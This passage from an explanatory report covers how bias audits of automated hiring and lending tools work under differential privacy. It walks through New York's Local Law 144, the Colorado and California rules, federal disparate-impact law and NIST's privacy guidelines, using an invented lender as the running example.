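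The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the rate is the share of each category that scores above the overall median. The summary must also state how many people the tool assessed whose sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a discrimination claim.

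The city's rules define the selection rate as the number of people selected in a category divided by the number in that category. A rate calculated from noisy counts is a different quantity. For group B at ε = 1, the exact and noisy rates both give an impact ratio of 0.86, so the difference doesn't matter in practice. For group C, the exact ratio is 0.87, but the earlier noisy example gave 0.94. An employer that published only 0.94 would probably be breaking the rules, and it should ask the city before relying on noisy counts for any category.

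The rules also use the category with the highest selection rate as the reference. In the loan data, this is A, the largest group. When there are many small categories, noise can give one of them the highest rate, which lowers every other category's ratio. An auditor working from noisy counts should therefore choose the reference group beforehand, but the city's definition doesn't allow that.

Small categories also create a privacy problem. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. If the loan table described job applicants, the ratio for C could be omitted, since C has only 0.7% of them. But the summary must still give the number of people in that category and their selection rate. A reader who sees "60 applicants, 43.3%" can work out that the employer selected exactly 26. If a category had two applicants and a selection rate of zero,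 the summary would reveal that neither was selected.

An employer can't fix this by publishing the exact summary and adding noise only to more detailed tables, because the guarantee of ε = 1 would no longer hold for the people counted in the exact summary. The best remedy would be for the city to let employers report noisy counts for small categories and state how much noise they added.

Auditors also cannot use estimated labels, such as those from BISG, because the city's published guidance does not let them infer race or sex. If an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit, it may use test data instead, but the summary has to include the source of that data. Several employers can also pool their records, which reduces sampling error and the effect of noise but can hide a disparity at one of them.

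Compliance with the law appears to be low. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and found 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within the law's narrow definition.

The city's enforcement has also been weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Fines start at up to $500 per violation and rise to a maximum of $1,500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

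Local Law 144 takes its racial categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 and five related reports. If it does so, the city's definition would refer to a federal requirement that no longer exists, which could make the law harder to apply. The city could avoid a dispute by listing the categories in its own law.

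### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed the strongest audit requirement of any US state. Organisations using high-risk systems would have had to review each one annually for discrimination, complete impact assessments and run a risk-management programme. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026. The state repealed the act the following month, before it had taken effect.

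The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require organisations to test for bias or assess impact. It applies to decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance from 1 January 2027, although a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Organisations must tell people when they use automated technology for such a decision. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

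Audits are still useful in Colorado because the state's discrimination laws continue to apply, and complying with the new act is no defence against them. Neither a developer nor a deployer can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other, so each has a reason to find disparities before a claimant does.

The act also requires notices and records that would help an auditor. Developers must notify deployers of any update likely to affect the system's results, and such a notice would be a natural reason to run a new audit. For three years, both must keep the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and logs of changes. An auditor could use these to tell whether a fall in B's ratio coincided with an update. But only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. The act also excludes advertising, so it wouldn't cover a system like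 Meta's delivery of housing ads.

One of California's two sets of rules, issued by its privacy agency, requires businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give notice, explain how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must also assess the risks to people's privacy and may consider discrimination as one of the harms, but the rules don't set a fairness measure.

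One exception could encourage audits by freeing employers from having to offer an opt-out for certain hiring and work decisions if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules don't specify how to show this, but an impact ratio with an interval would be much better evidence than a vendor's assurance. The rules matter less for the hypothetical lender, because California's privacy law exempts most personal data that federal financial-privacy law already covers.

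California's Civil Rights Council has separate rules for employers, in force since October 2025. Under these rules, an employer's testing for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, as are the quality of the testing, how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded. A noisy audit could count as such evidence, but an employer that chose ε = 0.1 would have trouble defending the quality of its figures for small groups. If an audit revealed a disparity and the employer ignored it, the audit could hurt the employer's case.

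### US federal law and the four-fifths rule

Under US law, a practice can be illegal because it has an unjustified effect on one group, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Disparate impact law is the main legal reason to measure selection rates, although federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it.

The change began in April 2025 with an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding (McGuireWoods, *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). Under those rules, data on unequal outcomes can still help to prove intentional discrimination (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability Title VI Enforcement*). The Federal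 Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026 (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact and don't treat a higher ratio as such evidence. A smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In 1988, the Supreme Court observed that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

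In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that disparate-impact law covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and that plaintiffs must show that the practice itself caused the disparity (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The government's personnel office then removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*).

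By October 2026, the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which notes that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

None of these steps changes Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Workers can still sue, and courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. Former agency leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. An employer that stopped measuring disparate impact now could still be sued over this year's decisions.

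Courts often ask how many standard errors separate two groups' selection rates, and treat more than two or three as suspicious. This makes the choice of ε legally important. If the loan data described hiring, the typical result for A and B would be:

| Data | Gap between A and B, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Exact | 4.2 |
| Noisy, ε = 1 | 4.2 |
| Noisy, ε = 0.1 | 2.7 |

B's ratio of 0.86 passes the four-fifths rule, but a gap of 4.2 standard errors would still interest a court. At ε = 0.1, the added noise makes the same disparity debatable. But that wouldn't protect the employer for long, because the plaintiff could ask the court to order the employer to hand over the exact records.

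If courts adopt the Justice Department's stricter view of causation, auditors will need to separate the model's effect from changes in the applicants. Comparing the old and new models on the same people, as described in the last section, would then be more useful than an impact ratio alone.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender needs to check the regulation's current version before deciding what a disparity means legally. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this act covers disparate impact. State laws may apply too.

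Regulation B has also given lenders a reason to keep audits confidential. It protects the results of some voluntary self-tests from use in court if the lender corrects any likely violation, but the lender can lose this protection by disclosing the results. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as a survey of applicants' race, not analysis of existing loan files. Before publishing a noisy table, a lender would need to determine whether its audit is protected and whether publication would forfeit that protection.

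### How to evaluate a claim of differential privacy

A regulator that accepts noisy figures has to judge both the fairness result and the privacy claim. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make re-identification impossible. Differential privacy can't support that promise because it doesn't reduce the risk to zero.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are voluntary and don't certify products. They arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid, in which each level depends on those below it. The top level covers ε and the unit of privacy, meaning whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee protects. The middle level covers the algorithm, its accuracy and any bias it introduces. The base covers security, access to the exact data and how the organisation collected it.

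For the lender's table, this leads to five questions:

1. **Does ε cover a person or an application?** An ε quoted per application understates the total for anyone who applied more than once.
2. **What is the total?** The lender should add up every release about the same people and state δ if it uses one.
3. **Is the mathematics right?** Using noise of scale 1 instead of 2 would double the true ε in the loan table. The randomised-response variant discussed earlier shows that even a published proof can understate ε.
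4. **Does the software match the mathematics?** Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers in ways that can reveal the exact count behind Laplace noise. Drawing whole-number noise with well-tested software avoids this.
5. **Who can see the exact data?** A small ε doesn't help if staff can copy the labels or the operator never deletes them.

Published accounts of the two large deployments, at Meta and LinkedIn, leave some of these questions unanswered. Guidehouse's reports give no ε for Meta, and LinkedIn's ε of 4.5 covers only one run.

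### What an adequate report contains

The Meta settlement is a precedent for accepting noisy compliance figures, but the parties negotiated it and it doesn't bind any other regulator. An operator that wants the same treatment has to show that the noise can't hide a violation. The next table lists what its report should contain, with entries for the invented lender. Items marked "Recommended" are inferred from the statistics and weaknesses covered in earlier sections and are not legal requirements. New York's requirements apply only to hiring tools, so the lender would be following them voluntarily.

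| Item | Entry for the invented lender | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio, with A as the reference group | New York requires the ratio, measured against the highest-rate category. Fixing the reference in advance is recommended |
| Population | All 9,060 applicants in the quarter, counted once each | New York requires the number of people and the source of the data. Counting each person once is recommended |
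| Model | Version, cut-off and dates of use | Colorado's required records may include the version. Publishing it is recommended |
| Source of labels | Self-reported before the decision, with the number missing | New York requires the source and the number unknown. An estimate of labelling error is recommended |
| Reason for using sensitive data | Why synthetic or anonymised data would not do | The EU requires this in the operator's records |
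| Privacy | ε = 1 for one applicant's whole record, Laplace noise of scale 2 on all six counts, and the total ε to date | Recommended, and consistent with NIST's guidelines |
| Intervals | 90% intervals including sampling error and noise: B 0.81 to 0.92, C 0.66 to 1.14 | Recommended |
| Omitted groups | None | New York requires the reason, size and selection rate for any omitted category |
| Decision rule | Pass if the whole interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25, fail if it lies wholly outside, otherwise undecided | Recommended |
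| Verdict | B passes, C is undecided | Recommended, because none of these laws sets a pass mark |
| Integrity | One run, registered in advance, with evidence that the noise was random | Recommended |
| Auditor | Name, and any ties to the lender | New York requires independence. Publishing any ties is recommended |

The privacy entry needs the most care, because "protected with differential privacy, ε = 1" leaves out most of what the reader needs. The lender could write: "Changing any one applicant's group and decision would change the probability of this table by a factor of at most 2.7. Lender staff who prepare the table can see the exact data until they delete it." The second sentence is there because the guarantee doesn't apply to those staff.

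The report should also state what will happen to an undecided group. For group C, the lender could commit to having someone who took no part in the original decisions review all 34 refusals.

For cases close to the threshold, the regulator could inspect the exact counts under a duty of confidentiality and publish only whether it agrees with the verdict. This would let it catch an operator that had chosen ε to get a favorable verdict. But publishing even that answer reveals something about the exact counts, and the stated ε does not account for this disclosure. The regulator should therefore do this sparingly, and the published report should mention the possibility so that applicants know who may see their data.
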